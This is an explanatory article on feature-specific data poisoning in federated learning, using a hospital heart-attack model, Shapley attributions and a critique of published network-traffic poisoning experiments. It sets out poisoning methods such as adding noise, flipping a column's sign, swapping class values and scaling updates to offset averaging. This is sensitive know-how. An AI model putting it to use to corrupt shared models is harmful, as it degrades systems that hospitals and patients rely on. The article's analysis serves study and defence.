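# Poisoning chosen tabular features in federated learning, and what model explanations reveal about it

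## What are federated learning, feature poisoning and feature attribution?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without pooling that data. Each participant, or client, trains on its own records and sends only a model update to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, so that users' photographs and messages would stay on the device. Interest has since spread to organisations that cannot easily exchange records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists reinsurance, drug discovery and the mining of electronic health records among the proposed uses.

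In federated learning, the central server cannot see clients' records. This protects the records, but it also prevents the server from checking them for data poisoning, in which a client corrupts its own data before training. In feature-specific poisoning, the client alters only one or a few chosen columns, such as blood pressure. Feature attributions are numbers that measure how much each column contributes to a model's output. They may help reveal the poisoning, because a model trained on a corrupted column may use that column differently.

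Suppose ten hospitals want a model to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. Each keeps a table with one row per patient and the same columns, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. These input columns are called features. Another column, the label, records whether the patient had a heart attack.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters of the global model, $w_t$, to the hospitals. In a federation of millions of phones it would pick a small random share of them, but ten hospitals can all take part every time. Each hospital $k$ then trains the model on its own table. It splits the records into small batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the prediction error. It may pass over the whole table several times before it returns its new parameters,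 $w_{t+1}^k$. The server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ is the number of records at hospital $k$, and $n$ is the total number of records. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins. In some systems, each client instead sends the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received, and the server adds the average difference to the old model. The result is the same if the server adds the full average difference without scaling it.

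A client with more records than the others can have much more influence on the global model. Suppose nine hospitals have 1,000 records each and a tenth has 3,000. The tenth hospital's weight is 3,000/12,000, or one quarter. If it returns a coefficient of 0.8 for blood pressure and the others return 0.4, the global model's coefficient is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly, but when they started from the same parameters, their average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Sending every client the same $w_t$ at the start of a round gives them a common starting point.

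The hospitals' data will differ even if every hospital is honest. One hospital serves an older district, and another measures blood pressure with different equipment. Researchers call such client data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and McMahan and colleagues treat it as a defining property of the federated setting. This matters for security because an unusual update may come from an honest hospital with unusual patients, not from an attacker.

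The ten hospitals have the same columns but different patients. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls this horizontal federated learning and gives the example of two regional banks with similar business and few common customers. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns about the same people. For example, a bank might have residents' income and credit ratings while an online shop has their browsing and purchases. This difference affects what an attacker can do to a column. In the horizontal case, each hospital has its own blood pressure column, so if one is poisoned, the model still learns from sound ones at the other hospitals. In the vertical case, a single party may be the only source for a column.

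### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. In the hospital example, the attacker controls the records of one or a few clients. The attacker may be the hospital itself, or someone who has access to its database but no control over the training software. Avent and colleagues consider data poisoning the more natural assumption when an attacker can influence how a client collects data but cannot change the updates directly.

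These two attackers differ in what they know about the model. The server sends the global model to every client, so a dishonest hospital can read all its parameters, while an intruder in the database may see none of them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a data poisoning attacker has no access to the global model's parameters or predictions. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) assumes an attacker with intermediate knowledge in a simulated health federation with tabular breast cancer data. This attacker knows the training protocol, the model architecture and its own data, but not the other clients' data or the settings of the defence.

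The share of clients an attacker could plausibly control depends heavily on the kind of federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that data poisoning attacks could in practice involve at most about 0.1% of clients when the clients are phones, because compromising devices at scale is expensive and risks discovery. That limit doesn't make sense for a federation of ten hospitals, where one dishonest member is 10% of the clients. Alruwaili and Moulahi test shares of 10%, 20% and 30%.

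Researchers disagree about how much hospitals have to fear from poisoning. Avent and colleagues expect that an adversary controlling a single client, who would be insignificant in a federation of phones, could have an enormous impact in a federation of a few organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is completely ineffective in federations of up to a hundred organisations, even when the server uses plain averaging. They add that contracts and professionally maintained software make tampering with the updates unlikely. But their data-poisoning attacks flip labels, and they measure the loss of overall accuracy. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a few hospitals could wreck the model this way, but it doesn't show how poisoning affects the model's use of one column.

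The server receives each hospital's parameters and record count and can identify which hospital sent them, but it never receives patient records. Some systems also hide each hospital's parameters from the server. Yang and colleagues describe a scheme that encrypts the parameters so that they can still be added up. This gives the hospitals more privacy but prevents the server from comparing their updates.

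### Poisoning features, labels and updates

A record is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ lists the feature values and $y$ is the label, 1 for a heart attack and 0 otherwise. In label poisoning, the attacker changes $y$ but not $x$. Alruwaili and Moulahi's version replaces $y$ with $1-y$ with a fixed probability. In feature poisoning, the attacker keeps the correct label but trains on altered features $\tilde{x}=x+\delta$. They also test a form in which $\delta$ can change every feature but has a total length of at most 0.05, so that the records still look right.

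Feature-specific poisoning instead requires $\delta$ to be zero outside the chosen columns. Within those columns, the attacker can make $\delta$ any size that keeps the values believable. A hospital could add 20 mmHg to every blood pressure reading, swap the readings of sick and healthy patients, or replace the column with random numbers from a plausible range. Avent and colleagues already mention replacing specific features as a way to poison data.

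In update poisoning, the attacker edits the parameters or gradients before they leave the hospital, instead of editing the table. One attack that Alruwaili and Moulahi test reverses their sign and multiplies them by five. Update poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, since an attacker can directly make any change to the update that altered data would cause. It can probably also make changes that altered data could not. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who edits the update can enter a gradient of 7, which no training record could produce. Avent and colleagues conjecture that update poisoning is provably stronger, but know of no formal result showing this. Data poisoning does have the advantage, as Alruwaili and Moulahi point out, that the update looks legitimate because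 the client really did train the model.

A backdoor attack can also work through a feature. The attacker plants a trigger, such as a cholesterol value of exactly 251, in training records that have the label the attacker wants, and the trained model then outputs that label whenever the value appears. The column's other values are left unchanged. Feature-specific poisoning instead corrupts the column's ordinary values, so the harm doesn't depend on a trigger appearing in a later patient's record.

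Here, a "targeted" attack is one aimed at a chosen feature. A hospital that poisons blood pressure, for example, has chosen a column and possibly no particular patient or class. In the security literature, "targeted" usually refers to the inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes an adversary who wants the model to misclassify a set of chosen inputs, and Shejwalkar and colleagues speak of specific sets or classes of input. An untargeted attack aims to reduce accuracy in general. An attack can therefore target a feature and still be untargeted in the security sense. Avent and colleagues observe that an attack on a feature present in all evaluation examples becomes untargeted in its effect, and every patient in the ten tables has a blood pressure.

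### Shapley values and SHAP

Research on explanations in federated learning is new. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies published up to April 2023 and found only one that measured how federated training influences a model's explanations. The explanation methods are older and come from ordinary, centralised machine learning.

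One popular family, SHAP, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit among the members of a team. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee deserves, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and average the differences. In a model the features are the employees. If $D$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$ to go on, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

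$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

With two features there are only two orderings, each with weight one half. Suppose the model gives a certain patient a risk of 0.44. With no information about her it would give the average risk, 0.20; with blood pressure alone, 0.30; with age alone, 0.26. Then

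$$\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12(0.30-0.20)+\tfrac12(0.44-0.26)=0.14$$

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(0.26-0.20)+\tfrac12(0.44-0.30)=0.10$$

The two values add up to 0.24, the difference between her risk and the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, shows that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. One of them, local accuracy, requires the attributions and the base value to add up to the prediction.

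A trained model cannot run without a value for age, so SHAP has to substitute one. It usually takes values for absent features from a background dataset, which is a sample of records, and then averages the predictions. The choice of substitute can change the attribution a great deal. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that includes sex and replaces absent values with zero. The attribution of sex for a male patient is 0 if the table codes men as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model that codes men as 1. Comparing attributions between two models therefore requires using the same background records for both, which is awkward in a federation because the patient records stay with the hospitals.

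For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$ the calculation becomes very short if one treats the features as independent. Adding feature $j$ to any group replaces its average $\bar{x}_j$ by the patient's own value and changes nothing else, so every difference in the formula is the same:

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

If the coefficient of blood pressure is 0.02 and the patient's reading is 150 against an average of 130, the attribution is 0.02 × (150 − 130) = 0.4. *Interpretabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey, confirms that the attributions of all features, calculated this way, sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

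Real columns are rarely independent, and there are two ways to treat this. The marginal version draws absent values from the background regardless of the features present, while the conditional version draws only values that fit them. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses two binary features that always take the same value, each being 0 or 1 half of the time. If the model uses only the first feature, $f=x_1$, the marginal version gives $x_1-\tfrac12$ to that feature and nothing to the second. The conditional version splits the credit equally, because the second feature's value determines the first's. Chen and colleagues note that the conditional version tends to spread credit to features the model does not use. This is a serious drawback for localisation, the task of naming the altered feature, because a change in the weight on one column would also show up in the attributions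 of correlated columns.

To rank features for a whole model, analysts commonly average the absolute attributions over $N$ reference records:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Without the absolute value, each feature's attributions in a linear model would average to zero when the reference records are also the background. With it, $I_j$ equals $|w_j|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean, so the ranking depends on the data as well as the coefficients. If blood pressure has a coefficient of 0.02 and an average distance of 15 mmHg, it scores 0.30. Age, with a coefficient of 0.03 and an average distance of 8 years, scores 0.24. Among patients whose ages lie an average of 12 years from the mean, age would score 0.36 and rank first, even though the model is the same.

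The number of evaluations needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, so for most models the software samples groups of features, and the estimates vary a little from run to run. Permutation importance is a simpler measure of how much the model's error grows when only one column is shuffled among the records. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* cites a result by Hooker and colleagues that, for linear models with standardised features, a feature's permutation importance increases with the size of that feature's coefficient.

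## What does altering one feature in some clients do to the shared model?

In a linear model, each feature's attribution is proportional to its coefficient, so for a fixed set of reference records, poisoning a column can change the attributions only by changing a coefficient. How far the coefficient moves depends on what the attacker does to the column, how many records the attacker controls, and how long each client trains between rounds. For a model with one feature, a few lines of algebra give the size of this change. The resulting figures are calculations, not measurements from a real federation.

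### A model with one feature

Let $x$ be blood pressure, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the average reading is 130 mmHg and the standard deviation is 20, a reading of 150 becomes $x=1$. The outcome $y$ is a number, such as a risk score, with $y=\beta x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and unrelated to $x$. The model predicts $wx$, so its weight $w$ should equal $\beta$. All ten hospitals hold the same number of records. Two of them, a share $\alpha=0.2$, replace $x$ with an altered column $\tilde{x}$ and leave $y$ unchanged.

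If a malicious hospital trains on its own table until the squared error stops falling, it arrives at the weight

$$w_{\text{mal}}=\frac{E[\tilde{x}y]}{E[\tilde{x}^2]}$$

The numerator measures how closely the altered column moves with the outcome. The denominator measures how large the column's values are and is also the curvature of the hospital's loss, meaning how steeply the error rises as $w$ moves away from its best value.

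If every hospital trains to the end and the server then averages, the global weight is the average of the local optima:

$$w_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\beta+\alpha\,w_{\text{mal}}$$

If someone could put all the records in one table and train a single model, the weight would be the pooled optimum:

$$w_{\text{pool}}=\frac{(1-\alpha)\beta+\alpha E[\tilde{x}y]}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha E[\tilde{x}^2]}$$

Federated averaging can end at either value or between them, depending on how much local training the hospitals do in each round.

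### Four ways to alter the column

**Added noise.** The malicious hospitals add a random number with variance 1 to every standardised reading, equivalent to an error with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. *RobustFed* (2021) calls this a noisy features attack. The noise is unrelated to $y$, so $E[\tilde{x}y]$ is still $\beta$, but $E[\tilde{x}^2]$ doubles to 2. The malicious hospitals' own weight is therefore $\beta/2$. Averaging the hospitals' weights gives $0.8\beta+0.2\times0.5\beta=0.9\beta$, while the pooled optimum is $\beta/1.2$, or about $0.83\beta$. This shrinkage is called regression dilution. Noise in $y$ would make the estimate less precise but would not shrink the weight towards zero.

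An honest hospital with a poor blood pressure cuff would cause the same shrinkage. Medical statisticians already have to combine studies that measure the same covariate differently. *GENMETA-Lite* (2026) presents an estimator for studies in which some covariates are missing or recorded only coarsely. In simulations, simpler methods, including a naive weighted average of the studies' estimates, had mean squared errors from about 4 to more than 100 times as large.

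**Flipping the sign** reflects each reading across the average, so 150 becomes 110. The column's spread does not change, but its relation to the outcome reverses, so the malicious hospitals' own weight is $-\beta$. The global weight is $0.8\beta-0.2\beta=0.6\beta$ by either formula. In general it is $(1-2\alpha)\beta$, so the attacker needs more than half of the records to reverse its sign.

Suppose the malicious hospitals replace every patient's reading with the mean, 130, which is 0 on the standardised scale. The gradient for one record is $-(y-w\tilde{x})\tilde{x}$, which is zero when $\tilde{x}$ is zero, so these hospitals return the weight they received unchanged. If training starts from $w=0$ and the honest hospitals train to convergence in each round, the global weight is $0.8\beta$ after one round, $0.96\beta$ after two and $0.992\beta$ after three. The attack slows learning but leaves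 the final weight at $\beta$. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) analyses the general case for quadratic losses, in which some clients' data carry no information about some direction in parameter space. Local training still converges to a fixed point if the other clients' data cover that direction.

This result depends on the constant being the mean. If the model also has an intercept and the malicious hospitals enter 150 for everyone, the pooled weight falls to $\beta/1.2$. The result would also fail under weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because the malicious hospitals' data don't constrain their weight and the penalty would pull it towards zero. However, a hospital can discard detail without much harm. If it sorts readings into bands and records the average of each band, its own best weight is still $\beta$.

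**Values from the other class.** This alteration needs a classifier. Suppose half of the patients had a heart attack, and blood pressure averages +1 in that group and −1 in the healthy group, with a variance of 1 in each. A logistic model with probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$ then has a correct weight of 2. The malicious hospitals give each sick patient a reading drawn from the healthy group, and vice versa. Their weight becomes −2, and averaging gives the shared model a weight of $0.8\times2-0.2\times2=1.2$.

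The pooled optimum is much lower, at about 0.71. In logistic regression, a record has little influence once the model predicts it correctly and with confidence, but a record that contradicts the model keeps nearly its full influence, so the poisoned records have a disproportionate effect for their number.

A malicious hospital could also change only the sick patients' readings so that they look like the healthy patients' readings. The column would then have no association with the label at that hospital, so the hospital's weight for it would be 0, and averaging would give 1.6. Swapping both groups' readings reverses the association instead. If the model has only one feature, this has the same effect as flipping all the hospital's labels, but with many features it does not, because the other columns still agree with the labels.

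| Alteration in 20% of records | Malicious clients' own weight | Global weight, many local steps | Global weight, one local step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 1 | $0.5\beta$ | $0.9\beta$ | $0.83\beta$ |
| Flipped sign | $-\beta$ | $0.6\beta$ | $0.6\beta$ |
| Replacement by the mean | as received | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| Other class (correct weight 2) | −2 | 1.2 | 0.71 |

### Why the number of local steps matters

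Averaging the local optima counts every record equally, whereas the pooled optimum also counts each hospital in proportion to the curvature of its loss. That curvature is twice as large for a noisy column as for a sound one, so the noisy hospitals' own weight of $\beta/2$ counts twice as much per record as the weight from the other hospitals.

*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) gives a formula that connects the two results for quadratic losses. With one feature and $M$ equal-sized clients it reduces to

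$$w_\infty=\frac{\sum_m c_m w_m}{\sum_m c_m},\qquad c_m=1-(1-\eta a_m)^K$$

where $w_m$ is client $m$'s own best weight, $a_m$ is its curvature, $\eta$ is the step size and $K$ is the number of local steps per round. The quantity $c_m$ is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that the client covers in one round. After a single step this fraction is $\eta a_m$, which is proportional to the curvature, so the result is the pooled optimum. After very many steps every client has covered the whole distance, all the fractions are 1, and the result is the plain average.

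In the noise example, with a step size of 0.1, the global weight settles at $0.833\beta$ for one local step, $0.855\beta$ for five, $0.872\beta$ for ten and $0.900\beta$ for fifty. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) finds that the end point depends, to a first approximation, on the step size multiplied by $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of local steps. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, describe this effect as training on a surrogate loss, whose minimum moves away from the true loss's minimum as the clients' learning rate changes.

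Research on federated optimisation usually treats this gap as a defect. *FedSplit* (2020) derives it for least squares, and *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves for a distributed linear regression that, with a small constant learning rate, several local steps lead to a sub-optimal solution, while one step leads to the optimum. But the optimum in these proofs is the best fit to all the clients' data, including any poisoned data, so missing that optimum can be an advantage under a noise attack. If the malicious hospitals add noise of variance 9, the pooled weight falls to $\beta/2.8$, or $0.36\beta$, while the average of local optima falls only to $0.82\beta$, because with many local steps a client cannot gain extra influence by making its values extreme.

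The sign flip creates no gap between the two end points because it leaves the curvature unchanged. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD* distinguishes covariate shift, a difference in how the features are distributed, from concept shift, a difference in how they relate to the outcome. The end points lie close together if either shift is small. The sign flip here is purely concept shift, so the end points coincide, but both are wrong by $0.4\beta$.

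Real federations may fall anywhere in this range. In the breast cancer simulation by Alruwaili and Moulahi, ten clients split 397 training records, and each passes over its portion five times per round in batches of 16, taking about 15 local steps on average. The clients use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, so the formula does not apply exactly.

### Dilution by honest clients

Averaging limits what one client can do through its data. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* found that training one client on wrong labels did not effectively make the global model misclassify chosen inputs, even when the number of mislabelled records was comparable to the size of the client's whole dataset. Editing the client's update directly did work, both on image data and on a table of US census records. The attacker offset the averaging by multiplying its update by the inverse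 of its averaging weight, a factor of ten in a federation of ten clients, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do.

When the hospitals differ in size, $\alpha$ is the malicious share of records, not of hospitals. In the earlier federation, where nine hospitals have 1,000 records each and a tenth has 3,000, the global weight falls to $0.5\beta$ if the large hospital flips the sign of its column, but only to $0.83\beta$ if a small one does. A larger hospital also takes more steps in each pass over its table, so it gets closer to its own optimum in each round. This raises its influence above its share of the records, though the extra influence disappears if every hospital trains to convergence in each round.

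If an attack continues throughout training, the weight approaches its end point and stays there, however many rounds follow. If the attack stops, the model recovers at a speed that again depends on the amount of local training. With one local step of size 0.1, ten clean rounds bring the weight in the noise example from $0.83\beta$ back to $0.94\beta$. With full local training at all the hospitals, one clean round restores $\beta$. If the attacker poisons every second round, the weight averages about $0.91\beta$ in the one-step case. With full local training, it alternates between $0.9\beta$ and $\beta$, and the final round determines which value remains. In the linear model, late poisoning is therefore more damaging than early poisoning. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) also examines how an attack's effectiveness depends on when it enters training.

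Client sampling makes the global weight fluctuate from round to round. Suppose 20 of 100 clients add noise of variance 1 and the server draws ten clients at random for each round. With full local training, each malicious client drawn lowers the global weight by $0.05\beta$. The average over rounds is still $0.9\beta$, but about one round in ten includes no malicious clients and ends at $\beta$, while a round with four malicious clients ends at $0.8\beta$.

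When the clients are phones, one that takes part in a training round may never take part again. Charles and Konečný cite a next-word prediction model that trained for 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each, so at most 1.5 million phones took part, while the keyboard app had more than a billion installs. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round, however, can keep the model at the poisoned weight.

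### Neural networks and boosted trees

Several of these results hold for neural networks only as tendencies. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) proves that federated averaging with exact gradients converges to a unique point beyond the quadratic case, provided that local training always brings two different models closer together, a condition neural networks generally do not meet. Still, *An Operator Splitting View* ran federated averaging on least squares, logistic regression and an image-recognition network, and the quality of the end point generally appeared to depend on the step size and the number of local steps.

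Noise has a similar effect in linear models and neural networks. In a linear model, adding noise of variance $s^2$ to the blood pressure column in a share $\alpha$ of the records adds $\alpha s^2w^2$ to the average squared error, which penalizes using that column. In a network that already fits well, a little noise acts approximately as a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the column. Replacing the column's values with their mean does more harm in a network than in a linear model, because the network's later layers still adapt to data in which blood pressure is uninformative, even though the first-layer weights for the column receive no gradient from the poisoned records.

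Poisoning one feature can also affect how the model uses unaltered features that interact with it. Suppose the outcome depends on the product of blood pressure and age, both standardised and independent. Flipping the sign of blood pressure in the poisoned clients then cuts the weight on the product to 0.6 of its original value, so the model also makes less use of age. The weights of features that are merely correlated with the poisoned one can change too, as the model uses them to compensate for the poisoned feature.

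Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, have no coefficients to average. In a common federated design, clients send totals of their gradients for each range of a feature's values, and the server adds these up to choose where to split, which is closer to training on pooled data. How a split treats a record depends only on which side of the threshold the record falls. If the threshold is 140 mmHg and a hospital adds 20 mmHg to every reading, only patients with true readings between 120 and 140 change sides.

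If a tree splits at the average blood pressure, and the mean outcome is $+m$ above the split and $-m$ below it, the split reduces the average squared error by $m^2$. Flipping the sign of the reading in 20% of the records shrinks the two means to $\pm0.6m$ and the reduction to $0.36m^2$. If those records are given the average reading instead, they all land on the same side of the split, and the reduction is $0.67m^2$. Replacement by the mean therefore damages a tree, even though it leaves the linear weight intact. The damage can also be abrupt. If a split on cholesterol reduces the error by $0.5m^2$, the tree would split on blood pressure in the clean data but switch to cholesterol at that point after the sign flip.

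If each hospital standardises its column after the alteration, using its own mean and standard deviation, a constant shift disappears. Without this step, adding 20 mmHg would lower the pooled weight to $0.86\beta$ in a linear model with an intercept. Local standardisation also makes noise of variance 1 less damaging. The malicious hospitals' own weight becomes $\beta/\sqrt2$, and the global weight is $0.94\beta$ for any number of local steps, because all the columns have the same variance. Local standardisation does not weaken a sign flip.

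### Evidence from noisy tabular data

The most relevant measurements come from a benchmark without an attacker. In *A Federated Learning Benchmark on Tabular Data*, Lindskog and Prehofer (2024) trained neural networks and boosted trees on public tables divided among ten clients. In one test they added Gaussian noise to the numerical features, at a level that rose from client to client up to 0.1. On the heart disease table, accuracy fell from 84.38% to 84.18% for a simple neural network and from 88.10% to 88.02% for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. They conclude that the noise did not significantly affect any model. The largest changes were in regression, where the squared error of another boosted-tree model on the wine quality table rose from 0.43 to 0.48, several times the variation between runs.

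The small losses are roughly what the algebra predicts. Even if 0.1 is a variance on standardised columns, the average noise variance over the ten clients is only 0.055, which gives a pooled weight of about $0.95\beta$. The extra squared error is the square of the missing weight, $(0.05\beta)^2$, or about 0.3% of the variance the feature explains. The weight shrinks because noise added after the labels are fixed also weakens the relation between features and labels, although Lindskog and Prehofer classify this noise as a change in the feature distribution that leaves that relation intact. They test every numerical column at once and report no change in the use of any one column.

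Stronger noise in more clients clearly damages the shared model. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) reports significant losses across all its tasks, with a worst case in which 15 of 20 clients train on severely noisy data. Its tasks include medical images, where the corruption affects whole pictures, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of altering one column in a table.

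Alruwaili and Moulahi use tabular data and include feature manipulation among their attacks. They report that with 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 75% and 85% across the attacks, but they give no separate result for feature manipulation. They also write that they "adjusted" the attack success rates to realistic values, so their figures are weak evidence for the size of any effect.

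## What have experiments with poisoned tabular features found?

The algebra for a linear model implies that altering one column in a small share of the records should change the shared model only slightly. One experiment that poisons a single column in one client's table reports much larger and more erratic changes, but its networks seem to have barely learned the task. Experiments with backdoor triggers give clearer results, but most use one pooled dataset or alter something other than a column's ordinary values.

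### One poisoned column in network traffic data

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, trained a neural network to distinguish malicious from harmless network traffic. They took 1,048,575 records from each of two public datasets, CIC and UNSW. For each dataset, they split 838,861 training records between two clients, poisoned one client and combined the clients' updates by federated averaging.

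To choose the column, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and ranked the columns by permutation importance. The most important column was the first in CIC and the second in UNSW. The attacker then replaced between 1% and 25% of the poisoned client's values in that column with values drawn at random from the same column. Because the client held half of the training data, these rates correspond to between 0.5% and 12.5% of all records.

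Nowroozi and colleagues' description of the attack is not fully consistent. In the text, they alter records labelled harmless, but their printed algorithm alters records labelled malicious. The algorithm also first replaces every value in the column with the average for the record's class. If the software did this, the column would reveal the label almost perfectly at the poisoned client, and the attack would be very different from the one in the text.

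An attack counted as successful if the server's accuracy and the attack success rate were both at least 0.40. By this rule, the attack succeeded at four of the ten poisoning rates on CIC and at nine of the ten on UNSW.

| Values altered at the poisoned client | CIC accuracy | CIC attack success rate | UNSW accuracy | UNSW attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.968 | not reported | 0.803 | not reported |
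| 1% | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| 2% | 0.269 | 0.281 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| 3% | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.843 | 0.819 |
| 4% | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.095 | 0.109 |
| 5% | below 0.35 | below 0.36 | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| 7% | below 0.35 | below 0.36 | 0.902 | 0.901 |
| 10% | below 0.35 | below 0.36 | 0.873 | 0.894 |
| 15% | below 0.35 | below 0.36 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 20% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.468 | 0.482 |
| 25% | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.902 | 0.906 |

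Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that feature poisoning is hard to detect because the server's accuracy stays high, whereas label flipping causes a sharp fall that reveals the attack. On CIC, however, most of the feature attacks also lowered accuracy enough for any server with a test set to detect.

### Do these figures show a stealthy attack?

More poison did not consistently do more damage. On CIC, the model's accuracy was 0.049 with 3% of the client's values altered, but with 25% altered it matched the clean model's exactly. On UNSW, eight of the ten poisoned models were more accurate than the clean one, by up to ten percentage points. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model that much, so accuracy probably varies by at least this amount between runs for other reasons. One possible reason is the learning rate, which Nowroozi and colleagues chose at random between 0.0001 and 0.0099. They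 report no repeated runs that would show how much this affects accuracy.

Drops this large are also hard to explain by poisoning. Altering 3% of one client's values affects 1.5% of all records. In the linear model with one feature, reversing the sign of 1.5% of the values would lower the weight only from $\beta$ to $0.97\beta$.

The clients' losses suggest another explanation, that the networks were almost undecided about most records. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for one record is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A network that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. After 20 passes over the clean data, the clients' loss was 0.641 on CIC and 0.679 on UNSW, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.51 for the correct class.

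A small change in the parameters of such a network can switch a large share of its predictions from one class to the other. The reported figures are consistent with this. Among the two clean models and the 33 poisoned ones with published losses, accuracy was below 0.5 in every model whose average client loss was above 0.693, and above 0.5 in every model with a lower loss. For example, the UNSW model with 20% of values altered had a loss of 0.694 and an accuracy of 0.468.

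If the model is switching between classes, the extreme accuracies may come from predicting the same class for every record. If 96.8% of the CIC test records belonged to one class, a model that always predicted that class would score 0.968, and a model that always predicted the other would score 0.032. In the results, the clean model, the model with 3% of labels flipped and the model with 25% of feature values altered all score 0.9680, while the model with 10% of labels flipped scores 0.0320. The test set has 104,857 records, so the three models with the same score differ by at most about ten correct predictions, although they trained on different data.

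Nowroozi and colleagues do not report the class balance or the accuracy for each class, so this explanation is an inference. If it's right, the networks had not even learned how common each class was. A model that gave every record a 96.8% probability of belonging to the larger class would have a loss of only 0.14.

### What the attack success rate measures

For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues reverse every label in the test set and use the model's accuracy on the reversed labels as the attack success rate. With two classes, reversing the labels makes every wrong prediction right, so the attack success rate is one minus the ordinary accuracy for any model, poisoned or clean. Each of the 20 reported pairs of accuracy and attack success rate sums to one, to within about 0.003. Under the success rule, a label-flipping attack can succeed only if accuracy lies between 0.40 and 0.60, so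 an attack that leaves accuracy high counts as a failure.

For feature poisoning, they replace each test record's value in the chosen column with the average for the other class. They do not say whether a correct or an incorrect prediction then counts as a success. It is probably a correct one, because the attack success rate stays within 0.034 of ordinary accuracy in every run with exact figures, including those where accuracy is close to zero. If so, a model that ignored the column would also have nearly equal rates, and a high attack success rate shows that altering the column at test time hardly affects the predictions, which is the opposite of a successful attack.

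A clean model might also meet the success rule, since its accuracy is well above 0.40 and its attack success rate would probably be similar. Nowroozi and colleagues give no attack success rate for the clean models, so readers cannot separate the effect of poisoning from the model's normal behaviour. They use feature importance only to choose the column, and do not report how poisoning changed the model's use of that column.

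In 2025 Nowroozi and colleagues published a journal version that describes ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client would then hold a tenth of the training data instead of half, as in the preprint, and altering 1% of its values would affect 0.1% of all records. But all 35 server accuracies for clean training, label flipping and feature poisoning match the preprint's to the last reported digit. Two federations of such different sizes are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the journal version is not independent confirmation. It still does not state the class balance, and it leaves out the seven feature-poisoning runs that failed.

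The journal version adds an attack called VagueGAN, which uses a generative network to produce poisoned records. With 1% to 5% of the client's data poisoned, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.29 on CIC and 0.18 to 0.31 on UNSW. Nowroozi and colleagues argue that the server can recognise this attack more easily because it changes every feature.

### Random deep feature selection

The defence in the journal version, random deep feature selection, trains the model on a random subset of 50 or 400 features. This is meant to prevent an attacker who doesn't know the subset from predicting how much the model will rely on a poisoned feature. Nowroozi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.982 and an attack success rate of 0.012 on CIC with 400 features and 25% of values altered. On UNSW, the 400-feature models had accuracies between 0.876 and 0.917 and attack success rates between 0.137 and 0.192. The 50-feature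 models were usually less accurate and had higher attack success rates.

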